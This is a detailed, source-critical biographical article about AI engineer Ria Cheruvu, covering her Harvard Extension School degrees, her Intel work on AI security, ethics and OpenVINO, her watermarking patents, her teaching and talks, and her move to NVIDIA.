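# Ria Cheruvu's Career: Harvard Extension School, Intel and NVIDIA

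## High school at 11 and two degrees from Harvard Extension School

Ria Cheruvu is an American engineer who works on artificial intelligence (AI). She joined Intel as an intern at 14 and became an AI software architect and generative AI evangelist. In 2025 she moved to the chip company NVIDIA, where she is a senior trustworthy AI architect. An AI software architect decides how the parts of an AI system fit together, from the hardware up to the user interface. An evangelist at a technology company explains and promotes its tools to developers and the public. Trustworthy AI is the industry's name for work on making AI systems secure, private, fair and explainable. People also call much the same work "responsible AI" or "ethical AI".

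Cheruvu finished high school in 2015, at 11. Her CV lists a bachelor's degree in computer science (2015 to 2018) and a master's degree in data science (2019 to 2020), both from "Harvard University". She earned them through Harvard Extension School, the part of Harvard that teaches mainly part-time and adult students, often online. It is separate from Harvard College, the undergraduate college most people think of as Harvard, and press accounts of her education tend to blur the difference.

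### An online high school and a change of university

Cheruvu went to Arizona Connections Academy, a free online public school. WTVR's *Meet the 10-year-old genius girl getting ready to graduate high school* profiled her in November 2014, when she was 10. By then she had spent five years at the school and was doing at least five hours of schoolwork a day. She planned to graduate by her 11th birthday but missed that target by a few months.

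Her graduation is well supported, since the school lists her as a graduate in its own profile, Connections Academy's *Ria Cheruvu*. The claim that she came top of her class is less well supported than the number of outlets suggests. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *11-year-old graduates high school, turns Ivy League* (2015) credits it to KPHO, an Arizona station. CBS News' *11-Year-Old Arizona Girl Set To Attend Harvard* repeats it alongside almost the same quotation from Cheruvu that KPHO used, so both probably rely on one local report.

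Press reports were less consistent about where she would go next. MTV's *This 10-Year-Old Is Headed To College, What's Your Problem?* gave her destination as Arizona State University (ASU). Two months before graduation, Cheruvu herself said she was "very euphoric about attending ASU" in an interview that a marketing firm conducted for the East Valley Mom Collective, a parenting site. She had told WTVR that she planned to earn a bachelor's degree and then go to Harvard for a master's. By the end of May 2015, she planned to earn the bachelor's at Harvard too. None of these outlets explained the change.

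None of them mentioned the Extension School either. Readers learned that the high school's star pupil had won a place at Harvard and was joining the Ivy League, so most would have pictured Harvard College.

### How the Extension School awards degrees

The word "extension" comes from the nineteenth century, when universities began offering college-level classes to working adults beyond the campus. In *New Names Proposed for Harvard Extension School Degrees*, Gibson (2026) traces Harvard's version to the Lowell Institute, which gave free public lectures in Boston from the 1830s. Harvard authorised a Department of University Extension in 1910, which became the Extension School, now one of the university's 12 degree-granting schools.

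Anybody may take a class at Harvard Extension School. Getting into a degree programme is harder, and students apply only after they have started taking Harvard courses. Under the autumn 2025 rules in the school's *Bachelor’s Degree Program Requirements*, prospective undergraduates take three four-credit courses, including one in academic writing, which they can join without applying. They apply to the degree programme during the third course, and can expect a place if they get a B or better in all three and keep their overall average at B or above. Connections Academy announced that Harvard had accepted Cheruvu before she started there, which is a little odd unless the procedure was different in 2015 or "accepted" was used loosely to mean she was allowed to enrol.

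The undergraduate degree is the Bachelor of Liberal Arts, or ALB. It takes 128 credits, normally 32 courses, and students can transfer up to half of the credits from other universities. At least 52 credits must come from courses taught by Harvard instructors and 60 from upper-level courses. Only eight credits must be earned on campus, which a student can do in two intensive weekends. Harvard Extension School's *Program Overview*, an older page with tuition for 2022–23, gives the earlier campus requirement as 16 credits.

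Harvard College awards a different degree, the Bachelor of Arts, as Pelletiere (2019) pointed out in *17-year-old graduates Harvard 11 days after he graduated high school*, an article about another very young ALB graduate. The College picks its students through a competitive application, mostly straight from school, and they study full time and in person. ALB students had an average age of 35, according to the older overview, and 63 per cent worked full time. The same university president confers both degrees at the same ceremony, but students get into the two programmes by very different routes.

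The full title of the Extension School's bachelor's degree is Bachelor of Liberal Arts in Extension Studies, whatever the graduate studied. Computer science is a "field of study" within it, roughly what other universities call a major. Cheruvu's CV lists a "Bachelor's degree in computer science", which is a fair description of what she studied but isn't the name of the degree. The same is true of her master's, because the Extension School offered data science under its Master of Liberal Arts in Extension Studies, or ALM.

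Students have complained about this for years (some carried rally signs reading "We Don't Study Extensions"), and Harvard is now changing part of it. On 1 December 2026 the Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted to replace the ALM with two degrees, a Master of Liberal Studies and a Master of Professional Studies, from April 2027. The university's governing boards must still approve the change, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Faculty Approve Proposal to Rename Division of Continuing Education, Rework Graduate Degrees* (2026). The faculty also renamed the division that houses the Extension School. The Crimson gives the new name as the Harvard School of Continuing and Professional Studies, while Weiss (2026), in *Harvard Renames Extension School Degrees*, gives it as the Harvard Division of Continuing and Professional Studies.

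The ALB keeps its title for now. It was not part of the proposal, and Harvard is reviewing it separately, as The Harvard Crimson had reported a month earlier in *Harvard Division of Continuing Education Proposes Renaming Division, Restructuring Graduate Degrees* (2026). In 2009, the faculty considered a similar plan that would also have removed "Extension Studies" from the ALB's name. The English professor Elaine Scarry objected that people could confuse the new degrees with those of Harvard College and the Graduate School of Arts and Sciences. People already confuse Cheruvu's degrees with those, even though hers have the old names.

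### Three years to the bachelor's degree

Cheruvu names the Extension School on her CV only beside a later teaching post, but her description of her studies fits the school. In an episode of Intel's podcast *What That Means*, she recalled that she could take some courses online and took others partly online and partly on campus.

Cheruvu's dates allow about three years for the 32 courses, or between ten and eleven a year if she transferred nothing. She probably had little to transfer because she came straight from high school, but her CV doesn't show whether she did. Harvard describes a common part-time pace as six courses a year, with two in each of the autumn and spring terms and one each in January and summer. At that rate, 32 courses take more than five years. Braxton Moral, the student in Pelletiere's story, also started at 11. He took six years and finished at 17, while also attending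 an ordinary high school.

Neither Cheruvu nor Moral could have started when they did under the present rules. The Extension School now requires undergraduates to have held a high school diploma for at least five years before starting coursework towards the degree. Cheruvu, who got her diploma in May 2015, would have had to wait until 2020, the year she finished her master's. Moral had no diploma when he began. Either Harvard introduced the rule later or it made exceptions.

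Cheruvu was probably 14 when she completed her bachelor's degree, though accounts vary even within a single podcast. Intel's host said she had completed it at 13, while Cheruvu, asked later in the same episode, said "about 13 or 14". According to news stories from the time, she was still 10 in November 2014 and had turned 11 by around March 2015, two months before her high school graduation. She therefore turned 14 between November 2017 and the spring of 2018. The Extension School awards degrees in November, February and May, and her CV lists the degree as ending in 2018. If she graduated at Harvard's main ceremony that May, where Engelmayer and Guillaume (2018) reported that Extension School students received their degrees alongside everyone else, she was 14. She could have been 13 only if she received the degree in February, or if the host was counting from her last course instead of the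 award.

Either age is extraordinary, and some accounts go further. Mashable called her "one of the youngest people to ever graduate from Harvard" in a November 2024 interview, which survives in a repost, Creative Collaboration's *Intel’s 20-year-old AI ethicist, who graduated high school at 11* (2024). That loose claim is plausible, because Moral made national news by finishing at 17. The stronger claim, that she is the youngest ALB graduate in Harvard's history, appears in copies of an old Wikipedia article and in a podcast host's question to her. It may well be true, but only Harvard could confirm it, from the ages of everyone who has taken the degree, and no Harvard source for it is known.

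### The master's degree, the Yale internship and the PhD

The master's in data science followed in 2019 and 2020. Cheruvu told the Intel host that she was 16 and had graduated "this year". That fits the dates on her CV and places the recording in 2020, although Intel published the episode in 2021. A conference biography, Underline's *Ria Cheruvu*, also mentions the degree, but it adds little evidence because speakers usually supply such biographies themselves.

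Her CV also lists a research internship at Yale University's Clinical Neuroscience Imaging Center, dated "2017 – Present", with Hal Blumenfeld as her mentor and principal investigator (the scientist who leads the research). She would have started at about 13, halfway through her bachelor's degree and before her career in industry. It is unusual for an internship to run for nine years alongside full-time jobs. Perhaps it is a loose connection that never formally ended, or perhaps nobody has updated the line. The CV is the only evidence for the internship, but press reports document her interest in the subject. CBS News reported in 2015 that she planned to take neurobiology at Harvard, and Mashable referred to a period of studying it.

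The evidence for a PhD is weaker still. The claim that she was working on one in 2024 comes from Mashable's interview. In the Intel episode, a few years earlier, she said she planned to pursue a PhD "soon" but was happy for the moment in Intel's research groups. Her CV lists no doctoral study, although it includes short course certificates and a coding challenge. She could have started a doctorate and left it off, but until a university or Cheruvu herself names a programme, the master's is the highest degree she can be said to hold or to have enrolled for.

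### What became of neural cryptography

In 2014 and 2015, nearly every report on Cheruvu mentioned neural cryptography, an unusual ambition for a 10-year-old. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that she was preparing to "major in neural cryptography" at Harvard. The Extension School's science concentration does not include that subject, and Cheruvu took computer science, the closest one it offers.

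Neural cryptography uses artificial neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers, to encrypt and decrypt data. In an ordinary cipher, people write the steps that turn a message and a secret key into scrambled text. In neural cryptography, a network learns the steps through training. The best-known version, from Google, trains three networks together. The first turns a message and a key into scrambled text, the second is trained to recover the message with the same key, and the third, an eavesdropper, is trained to recover it without the key. Training pushes the first two towards scrambled text that the second can read and the third can't. Others have since built on this work, including the engineer Joshua Tyler. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga describes a network of his that learns to combine a key with the data so that each encryption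 is unique to its key and the receiver can still recover the message.

As a child, Cheruvu had a more biological idea of the field. She told the East Valley Mom Collective that it meant studying the functions of the brain to develop new encryption algorithms, and in the interview that MTV quoted, she mentioned it together with preventing Alzheimer's disease. By the time of the Intel podcast, she used the standard definition and shared the usual scepticism. She said that researchers were discouraging the approach and that there was little evidence it was good enough compared with alternatives such as homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data while it stays encrypted, or differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's record noticeably affects the result. She still saw "some value" in the approach.

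This was a passing remark in a conversation about her schooling, and the comparison is rough, since differential privacy is a way to protect data but not a form of encryption. The doubt behind it is still reasonable. When a network learns to defeat one eavesdropper in training, that is evidence only that the scheme works against that eavesdropper. A cipher also has to withstand cleverer attackers who use different methods.

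Neural networks are also poorly suited to ordinary cryptography. Schneier (2025), in *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems*, highlighted research on this mismatch. Ciphers work on bits, which are either 0 or 1, while a neural network works on real numbers, using multiplication, addition and a rule that turns negative values into zero. Ciphers aren't defined for an input of 0.5, but a network that implements one will still return an answer, so the designer has to consider what that answer could reveal. Cheruvu raised a separate problem, which concerns ciphers that a network creates itself rather than known ciphers built inside one.

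She told Intel's host that she started her bachelor's degree intending to pursue neural cryptography and found other subjects and methods as she explored AI more widely. By the end of her master's she was working on nearly the reverse problem, which was how to protect neural networks, and the data people feed them, from attackers.

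## From Intel intern to AI architect, and the move to NVIDIA

Cheruvu applied to Intel in 2018, at 14, after finishing her bachelor's degree. In a Mashable interview reposted by Creative Collaboration, she recalled that she was then choosing between neuroscience and something closer to pure computing. Her father then worked at Intel, and she knew its local campus from high school field trips. She said in *Ethics in AI* (2023), an episode of Intel's podcast *Technically Speaking*, that taking on a 14-year-old intern required legal paperwork and a review, which a mentor handled.

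She told the 2B Bolder Podcast that she interviewed with three teams and all three accepted her. Her descriptions of the two she turned down vary. In 2023 she recalled that one did theoretical work on AI and healthcare and the other did software development and profiling (measuring where a program spends its time). In 2024 she described one as "pure math and AI" and the other as leaning towards neuroscience. Both times she said she chose the team working on deep learning and hardware.

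Cheruvu's first job at Intel was in optimising deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks. This work reduces the memory or computation a network needs on a given chip. For example, storing each of the network's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the memory they take up to a quarter, usually with some loss of accuracy.

Mashable's introduction instead says that Intel hired her for its "ethics team" while she was still completing her degree. Her own answers in the same article contradict both details. She said that she applied after graduating and that she had been looking at ethical AI for "about two to three years", or since late 2021 at the earliest. The interviewer probably mistook a later job for her first one. Cheruvu's estimate is also a little too short, because Intel was already calling her its lead architect for AI ethics by March 2021.

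### An ethics title and a security job

Her CV has a single entry for Intel, from 2018 to 2025, under her last title there, so it doesn't show when her internship ended. The best evidence is an episode of Intel's *What That Means*, in which she said she had joined as an intern about two years earlier and had become a full-time employee "this year". The episode is dated 3 March 2021 in the podcast feed that carried it (Cyber Security Inside, 2021), but she most likely recorded it in 2020, the year she finished her master's. She therefore probably became a full-time employee in 2020, at 16.

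The host introduced her as lead architect for AI ethics in Intel's Internet of Things Group, which dealt with connected devices such as cameras, shop kiosks and hospital equipment. Most of the work she described was security, though her title suggests policy work. She said she had come to Intel's AI security effort through her master's and earlier research with open-source communities.

One problem she explained was model extraction, in which an attacker copies a company's AI model without access to its file. The attacker sends the model questions, records its answers and their confidence scores, and uses these to reconstruct the model. For example, suppose a model scores loan applications as *a* × income + *b* × debt + *c*, and reports the score. An attacker who enters zero for both income and debt learns *c*. Entering an income of 1 and a debt of 0 gives *a* + *c*, and the reverse gives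 *b* + *c*, so three questions are enough to work out the whole model. Real networks have far too many numbers to recover this easily, and attackers usually train an imitation on the answers instead.

She also discussed federated learning, a way to train a model across many devices without collecting their raw data. Each device computes an update to the model and sends only that update to a central server, which combines it with the others. To show why this mattered for Intel's devices, she described a walk-in health kiosk that could recommend a medicine without sending the customer's records to a server.

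Cheruvu's ethics title applied to one business group, not to the whole of Intel. In the 2023 episode, she named Lama Nachman, whom she called her mentor, as the person leading the company's responsible AI efforts, though the host suggested that Cheruvu was perhaps the "moral compass" of its AI. Within her group, Cheruvu led a team that developed a tool for explainable AI, which helps people see why a model gave a particular answer. Among other methods, the tool used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result. A developer might discover from them that a model which seems good at recognising wolves is really detecting the snow behind them.

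### From the Innovation stage to evangelism

Cheruvu appeared on stage with Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, at the company's Innovation conference in 2022. In an episode of Cyber Security Inside recorded with her in the green room straight afterwards, Intel's host, Camille Morhardt, said that Cheruvu had just been on stage with Gelsinger, and gave her age as 18 and her title as AI ethics lead architect. The year fits both her age and her remark that Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, had sprung up everywhere within two months.

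She still had the ethics title in February 2023, when her biography in Metis Strategy's *Ethical AI* (2023) placed her in Intel's "Network and Edge engineering group". It also says she was developing trustworthy AI for the "Internet of Things Engineering Group". Intel's host still used the Internet of Things name that October, so somebody was probably copying an old biography, and her work may not have changed when her group did.

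By July her title had changed. UXL Foundation's *Ria Cheruvu AI 2023* (2023) calls her an "AI SW Lead Architect and AI Evangelist", with no mention of ethics. In October Intel introduced her as an AI software architect and generative AI evangelist, the title also on her CV. Generative AI produces text, images or sound. She said that as an architect she looked at how generative models were changing and how Intel's software could run them more efficiently. As an evangelist she made short demos and tutorials to help developers quickly understand what a model did and how to use it. Ethical and explainable AI had become a smaller part of her job, under what she called "path finding", or exploring technologies that Intel might adopt later.

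By then she was working on the team behind OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running AI models. Developers build models in several frameworks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, each with its own format. OpenVINO converts these models into a common format, optimises them, and runs them on Intel's processors and graphics chips, among other hardware. Intel started the toolkit for computer vision (software that interprets images) and later extended it to generative AI. This work was close to the subject she had picked as an intern, so AI ethics looks more like a phase in the middle of her Intel career than its main focus.

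In 2023 she worked on a demo for that year's Innovation conference that chained several large language models together, each using the previous one's output as its input. She said that managing the dependencies could be "a nightmare". For example, if four models each give a usable answer 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works only about 81 per cent of the time.

Cheruvu also published an article in *Computer*, a magazine of the engineering society IEEE, in 2022. In 2024 she gave a talk at SIGGRAPH, a leading computer graphics conference, on real-time generative AI for a PC game. This is demanding because a game running at 60 frames a second has less than 17 milliseconds to draw each frame, and a generative model on the same machine uses computing power that the graphics also need.

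Cheruvu told Mashable in November 2024 that she was "gearing back more to technical architect roles". Her title had changed from deep learning engineer to AI architect, which she gave as an example of how "AI" had replaced more specific terms.

### One watermarking invention, three patents

Cheruvu began inventing early in her time at Intel. The host of *What That Means* said she had two patents pending on protecting AI intellectual property, with others on AI security and ethics on the way. The US patent office has since issued four patents that name her as an inventor, according to Patent Leaderboard, which compiles patent records.

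| US patent | Issued | Title |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11514365 | 29 November 2022 | Immutable watermarking for authenticating and verifying AI-generated output |
| 11977962 | 7 May 2024 | Immutable watermarking for authenticating and verifying AI-generated output |
| 12153722 | 26 November 2024 | Apparatus, systems, and methods to protect hardware and software |
| 12340291 | 24 June 2025 | Immutable watermarking for authenticating and verifying AI-generated output |

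The three watermarking patents have the same two inventors, Cheruvu and Anahit Tarkhanyan, and probably cover one invention. Intel applied for the second on 16 November 2022, 13 days before the first was issued. That timing fits a "continuation", which US law allows an applicant to file while an earlier application is still open. A continuation keeps the original description but makes new claims, the numbered statements that define what the patent protects. Companies often file them to protect different aspects of an idea. If the three patents do cover one invention, Cheruvu's four US patents cover two inventions in total.

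An AI watermark is a mark tied to a model's output that lets people check later where it came from. The inventors' version relies on a registry of AI models, in which every model has its own identifying number. Cheruvu and Tarkhanyan (2024), in *Immutable watermarking for authenticating and verifying AI-generated output*, the second of the three patents, describe a monitoring system that works like this:

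1. The system receives content from an edge device, meaning a computer close to where the data originates, such as a smart camera. The content is what a machine learning model on the device produced from the material it captured. The system also receives content from an adversary.
2. It receives a digital signature that goes with the device's content.
3. It processes the signature to extract the model's identifying number.
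4. It checks that number against the shared registry.
5. If the number is valid, it passes the content on to the application where somebody will use it.
6. If it can't link a piece of content to a valid number, as with the adversary's, it refuses that content.

Suppose a camera watches a warehouse gate at night. Its model is number 4821 in the registry, and it reports "02:14, one person at the gate". A burglar who has broken into the network sends a false report to the guard's screen, "02:14, gate clear". The monitoring system extracts 4821 from the signature on the first report, finds it in the registry and shows the report to the guard. The second report has no signature, so the system doesn't show it to the guard.

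The burglar could try copying the signature from the real report onto the false one. An ordinary digital signature prevents this because the sender computes it from the message and a secret key, so a signature made for "one person at the gate" doesn't match "gate clear". He could also record a genuine "gate clear" report on a quiet night and replay it during the burglary. To stop that, the signed message needs to include something like the time, and the system has to check that the time is recent.

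"Immutable" is therefore a slight overstatement. A signature can't stop anyone from altering a report, but it lets the recipient detect the change. It also shows only which model produced the report, so the guard can't use it to check whether the model was right. If the camera mistakes a person for a shadow, its false "gate clear" report still passes every check.

The Daily Upside's *Intel’s AI Watermarking Patent Signals Big Tech’s Responsible AI Push* describes one of the wider uses in Intel's filing, a publishing platform that would distinguish AI-generated work from human work and block anything unverified. People's own work could carry a "generic" identifier. This seems much harder than guarding a warehouse, where the owner controls every camera and can insist that each one signs its reports. Most writing and pictures online have no such signature. If somebody strips the signature from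 an AI-written article, the platform can't distinguish it from an unsigned article by a person, so it has to accept both or refuse both.

Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told The Daily Upside that human-made content might need compulsory watermarks too, and that some further steps could lead to unwanted surveillance. The registry is also limited because it can identify only models that their makers have registered. As The Daily Upside noted, Intel had not created widely available generative models, so it would have needed the cooperation of companies that had.

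Intel owns the second watermarking patent, as is usual for inventions by a company's engineers. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it isn't evidence that the owner has built it.

### Her other filings

Cheruvu shares US patent 12153722 with five co-inventors, including Tarkhanyan. On the *Patents* page of her website, she describes it as a way to protect proprietary functions and other content in hardware and software, using a domain-specific circuit and interface. It may be one of the two intellectual property patents that Intel's host mentioned. The page gives the number of a European application, EP4020266A1, but doesn't mention the US patent, so it slightly understates her record.

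The page also lists an explainable AI invention, numbered WO2024058823A1. It coordinates several explanation methods within one computing system using a schema, a formal description of how the parts fit together. The subject matches her explainability work as a team lead. The "WO" means this is an international application, which keeps open the option to seek patents in many countries but never becomes a patent itself. National or regional patent offices grant patents separately.

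### An unnamed start-up, then NVIDIA

Late in her time at Intel, Cheruvu took on a six-month consultancy. Her CV dates it to 2024 and 2025 and lists the client only as a "Stealth Startup", a young company that keeps its plans private. The company was developing an AI governance platform to automate regulatory compliance. Cheruvu lists herself as technical advisor, lead engineer and the main technical contributor. She worked with policy experts to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and built a "functional MVP", a first version with just enough features to use.

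A rule might require a company to keep records of how it tested an AI system. Software can't enforce that rule until somebody decides which records count, who has to supply them and what happens if one is missing. Cheruvu's CV lists some formal preparation for this work, a 2024 certificate as a lead implementer of ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The CV is the only evidence for the consultancy, and outsiders can't check what became of the platform without the client's name.

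Cheruvu moved to NVIDIA in 2025 as a senior trustworthy AI architect. Many companies train and run AI models on NVIDIA's chips, so her work still involved both AI and hardware. She writes on her website that she designs and influences "high-stakes AI systems" for settings where security, privacy and regulation matter, and helps organisations turn research ideas into usable systems.

That account is still on the site in 2026, but it doesn't mention any product, team or project. Its list of specialities includes machine learning security, fairness, reinforcement learning and "computational models of intelligence". The list is almost the same as the one in her February 2023 Intel biography, so the account is a better guide to the expertise she brought to NVIDIA than to her work there.

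## Teaching, talks, honours and press profiles

Cheruvu began teaching in 2020, the year she finished her master's degree. According to her CV, she was a teaching assistant that year for a Harvard Summer School course, Visualization and Communication with Data. In 2021 she was a teaching fellow for the data science "precapstone" and capstone at Harvard Extension School. A capstone is the large project that ends a degree, and the precapstone prepares students for it. Teaching assistants and fellows help the instructor, usually by leading small classes, answering questions and marking work. She was 16 in the first post and about 17 in the second, so many of her students were probably much older.

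On *Data Science Mixer*, a podcast from the data software company Alteryx, she described the second post as work on "the same curriculum that I graduated from". Later biographies merge the two posts. The one on Pluralsight's site describes her as "having previously taught for Harvard University", which is true but will suggest to most readers that she was a lecturer.

She also told Alteryx that she thought data science teaching had a gap, because universities split the subject into separate courses on data mining, tuning machine learning models and deep learning. She saw how the parts fit together only when she took a course on processing big data, where she joined several tools into a "pipeline", the full chain from raw data to something a user can open. She advised beginners to pick about three tools and build one complete pipeline with them.

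### Courses for five companies

Cheruvu's website lists five online course companies for which she has taught: Pluralsight, Udacity, ELVTR, Educative and Eduonix. Udacity and Pluralsight list her on their own sites, and Pluralsight credits her as a co-author of a series on data literacy. She was lead instructor of an Eduonix course on deploying machine learning models (putting trained models into everyday use), according to Udacity (2022), which probably took this from her own biography. The evidence for Educative and ELVTR comes only from her biographies.

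Her best-documented course is Ethical AI, which Udacity launched in December 2022 for engineers and product managers who already know some machine learning. Udacity rates it as intermediate and allows four weeks for five lessons and a project. The first two lessons cover the basic ideas and how an organisation can set ethical principles. In the third, students learn to identify types of bias and measure the harm, and in the fourth they try and compare ways to reduce it. The fifth covers regulation, auditing and explainability.

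The comparison in the fourth lesson matters because measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a bank's model considers 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay. The model approves 54 of those 60 and 36 of those 40, which is 90 per cent of the good borrowers in each group. It also approves 15 per cent of the bad borrowers in each group (6 of 40 in A and 9 of 60 in B). These rates are equal, but the model approves 60 applicants from A and only 45 from B, which looks like bias against B. Unless the bank ignores who is likely to repay, it can equalise the approval rates only by treating similar borrowers differently according to their group, so somebody has to decide which measure matters more.

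For the final project, students analyse a use case, reduce its bias and write a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, testing and limitations. In *Season 1 Episode 1* (2023) of Intel's *Technically Speaking*, Cheruvu called model cards one of her favourite parts of ethical AI. Udacity dates the course's last update to 15 December 2022. If so, the lesson on regulation predates the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024.

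She also teaches a much shorter Udacity course, *Discovering Ethical AI*, a single one-hour lesson that requires no prior knowledge. In *Udacity Unveils 'Discovering Ethical AI' Course*, Lucariello (2024) reported from the company's blog that it would be free until 11 May 2024. It is still free in 2026, and Udacity updated it that August. Its 83 reviews average 4.7, though one of the more detailed reviewers asked for more depth.

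In the 2B Bolder Podcast episode *#122 Ria Cheruvu AI Architect, ML Engineer and Data Scientist*, Cheruvu said she had taught "eight courses so far in the past two years" and was preparing another, on job interviews in data science and machine learning. The episode page has no date, but she probably recorded it in December 2024 or early 2025. She called her November 2024 Mashable interview recent and mentioned new excitement about quantum computing after a Google announcement, and Google unveiled its Willow quantum chip that December. Ethical AI launched about two years before the recording, so the eight courses don't include her Harvard posts. She didn't name the courses, and it isn't clear whether an hour-long lesson counts as one.

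She did some of her teaching for Intel. In the Mashable interview reposted by Creative Collaboration, she said she had been part of the company's "digital readiness" programmes, which involved visiting community colleges and creating free AI lessons. The five million people she mentioned were everyone those programmes had trained, not her own students.

### Conference talks

Her website lists talks at TEDx, Women in Data Science, the DEF CON IoT (Internet of Things) Village and the QS EduData Summit. Organisers or her employer documented her talks at three of these four events at the time.

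The earliest was at the Women in Data Science conference for the Seattle area, which took place online on 27 April 2021. WiDS Puget Sound's *2021 Women in Data Science Puget Sound Conference* (2021) describes it as a local "satellite event" of a worldwide initiative. Biographies that mention only "Women in Data Science" therefore make it sound rather larger than it was. Her subject was how researchers can find new ideas in a crowded field. She later explained the method to Alteryx, whose host had discovered her through this talk. It borrows questions from three familiar kinds of work:

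- A research paper has to review earlier work, so its author asks what is new and what the smallest worthwhile project would be.
- A patent puts more weight on novelty. An inventor also asks how anyone could detect that somebody else was using the idea.
- An open-source project has to work for strangers, so its developer asks how they will install it and what they will do with it.

She said she mostly used the third in her own work at Intel. She applied it to a tool she designed for checking AI models, showing users the most useful results straight away and leaving the finer controls for those who wanted them. She also described herself as "still a novice when it comes to innovating ideas", although she already had patents pending.

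On 7 August 2021 she gave two talks at the IoT Village, a specialist area within the large hacker conference DEF CON. Intel's *Media Alert* (2021) lists both as free online sessions. Her solo talk, "Ethics at the Edge", was about what AI ethics means for connected devices. She gave the other, on security standards for such devices, with two Intel colleagues, including Anahit Tarkhanyan, her co-inventor on the watermarking patents. Handelman's *DEFCON 29 IoT Village* (2021) notes that DEF CON later put the solo talk on YouTube.

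She discussed the subject of the solo talk at more length with Alteryx. If a surveillance camera runs an AI model and authorised staff can open the device to check it, somebody has to decide how far to trust those staff and how much power to give them over the model's decisions. Automatic checks could help them, for instance by detecting "drift", when the data a model receives stops resembling the data it learned from. A camera trained on summer footage might start missing people in heavy coats. But a small device has little spare computing power, so the checks have to run in the background without using much of it. She wanted the checks to alert a person instead of acting on their own.

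QS, which publishes university rankings, held its EduData Summit in the United Nations Delegates Dining Room in New York from 8 to 10 June 2022. QS's *How AI can benefit education and educators* (2022) lists Cheruvu among the keynote speakers and gives the theme as "Education and the Pursuit of Curiosity". She said her keynote drew on her own schooling to suggest where AI could help students. One idea was a system that matches students' interests and talents to the skills they need, which she thought would be most useful in open-ended projects. The article is dated 6 June, two days before the summit opened, but describes her talk in the past tense, so it was probably written in advance or edited afterwards.

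The TEDx talk is the hardest to trace because her biographies don't give its date, venue or subject. A UXL Foundation speaker biography mentioned TEDx in July 2023, so she must have spoken by then. Local groups organise TEDx events under licence from TED, so the name alone gives little indication of the size of the audience.

### Honours and certificates

Cheruvu's CV puts awards, qualifications, courses and volunteering under one heading, "Certifications and Awards". Sorting them leaves one public honour.

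| Entry | Year | Organisation | What it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Developers to Watch | 2023 | cnvrg.io | Place on a published list |
| Lead Implementer, ISO 42001 | 2024 | PECB | Professional certificate |
| Intel Technical Lead | 2023 | Intel | Probably a role or internal title |
| Google Summer of Code Mentor | 2024 | Google | Mentoring |
| Cryptography Academy, Level One | 2024 | Intel | Course |
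| Introduction to Human-Centered Design | 2024 | Not given | Course |
| Days of Code | 2024 | Women Who Code | Participation |
| IBM Quantum Challenge | 2020 | IBM | Participation |

The honour is less independent than it looks, because her employer owned the company that put her on the list. Intel bought that company, cnvrg.io, which makes software for managing machine learning projects, in 2020. But the list also included people from DeepMind, Spotify and Meta. Everyone on it answered the same two questions, about what it takes to succeed in AI and where the field would go in five years, so it was closer to a set of short interviews than to a judged prize.

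The ISO 42001 certificate is the most substantial qualification on the list. PECB trains and certifies individuals in international standards. A lead implementer knows how to set up the policies, responsibilities and risk checks that the standard requires of organisations using AI, and a lead auditor checks whether an organisation has done so. The certificate is Cheruvu's own and doesn't mean that Intel, NVIDIA or her start-up client met the standard.

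Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source software, and participating projects supply the mentors. Cheruvu probably mentored for OpenVINO, since she worked on that team at Intel and the toolkit has taken part in the programme. "Intel Technical Lead" appears to be a job title rather than a prize, since Udacity's course page calls her a "technical lead at Intel".

### Podcasts and press

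Much of the coverage of Cheruvu as an older teenager and adult came from Intel. Its podcast Cyber Security Inside (2021) advertised its first interview with her with the lines "The most fascinating part? Ria is only 16!" Intel later headed part of a page on AI ethics "Ria Cheruvu, A Young Ethics and AI Genius". The podcast's host said in the first interview that Cheruvu had finished her bachelor's degree at 13, but said 14 in the second, in 2022.

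In Alteryx's interview, by contrast, the host never mentioned Cheruvu's age and twice asked her for concrete examples when her answers became general. It is the most useful of these interviews for learning how she worked.

In February 2023 she appeared on *Technovation*, a podcast by the consultancy Metis Strategy. The episode covered explainability, fairness, the skills she looked for when hiring, the rise of ChatGPT and her early start. Metis had no obvious tie to Intel, but it relied on her standard biography to introduce her.

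*Technically Speaking*, produced by Intel, followed that October with Cheruvu as its first guest. The host told her he had "had a look at your bio", and his introduction followed it closely. He asked some reasonable questions, including whether Intel had faced a difficult ethical problem with its own AI software and how it had resolved it. Cheruvu replied that generative AI was a big one and talked about disclaimers and model cards, but didn't describe a particular case. The host then moved on to inclusive AI.

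Of the four main profiles from 2023 onwards, only Mashable's came from a general news outlet. The interview focused on "human-centered" AI, hype and what her generation could contribute. It included her criticism that more AI development "doesn't make sense" in some areas. Mashable was independent of her employer, but it still made mistakes about her hiring.

These profiles often share wording as well as facts. Moreno, in *Conference Video*, posted Cheruvu's biography for the 2021 Seattle-area talk, which lists the odd phrase "uncertain AI" among her specialities. The phrase probably means AI that can estimate how unsure it is, and her website now uses "uncertainty-aware AI". "Uncertain AI" also appears in the introductions by Metis, *Technically Speaking* and 2B Bolder, so they agree about her expertise only because they repeat the same biography.

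2B Bolder is a podcast about women's careers hosted by Mary Killelea, a former marketing strategist at Intel. She and Cheruvu talked mostly about mentors, confidence and how to get into AI. Cheruvu said she hoped to be chief executive of a multinational corporation in five or ten years. Killelea was openly admiring and didn't question the biography she read out. When she repeated the claim that Cheruvu was Harvard's youngest ALB graduate, Cheruvu thanked her and began talking about high school, without confirming or correcting it.
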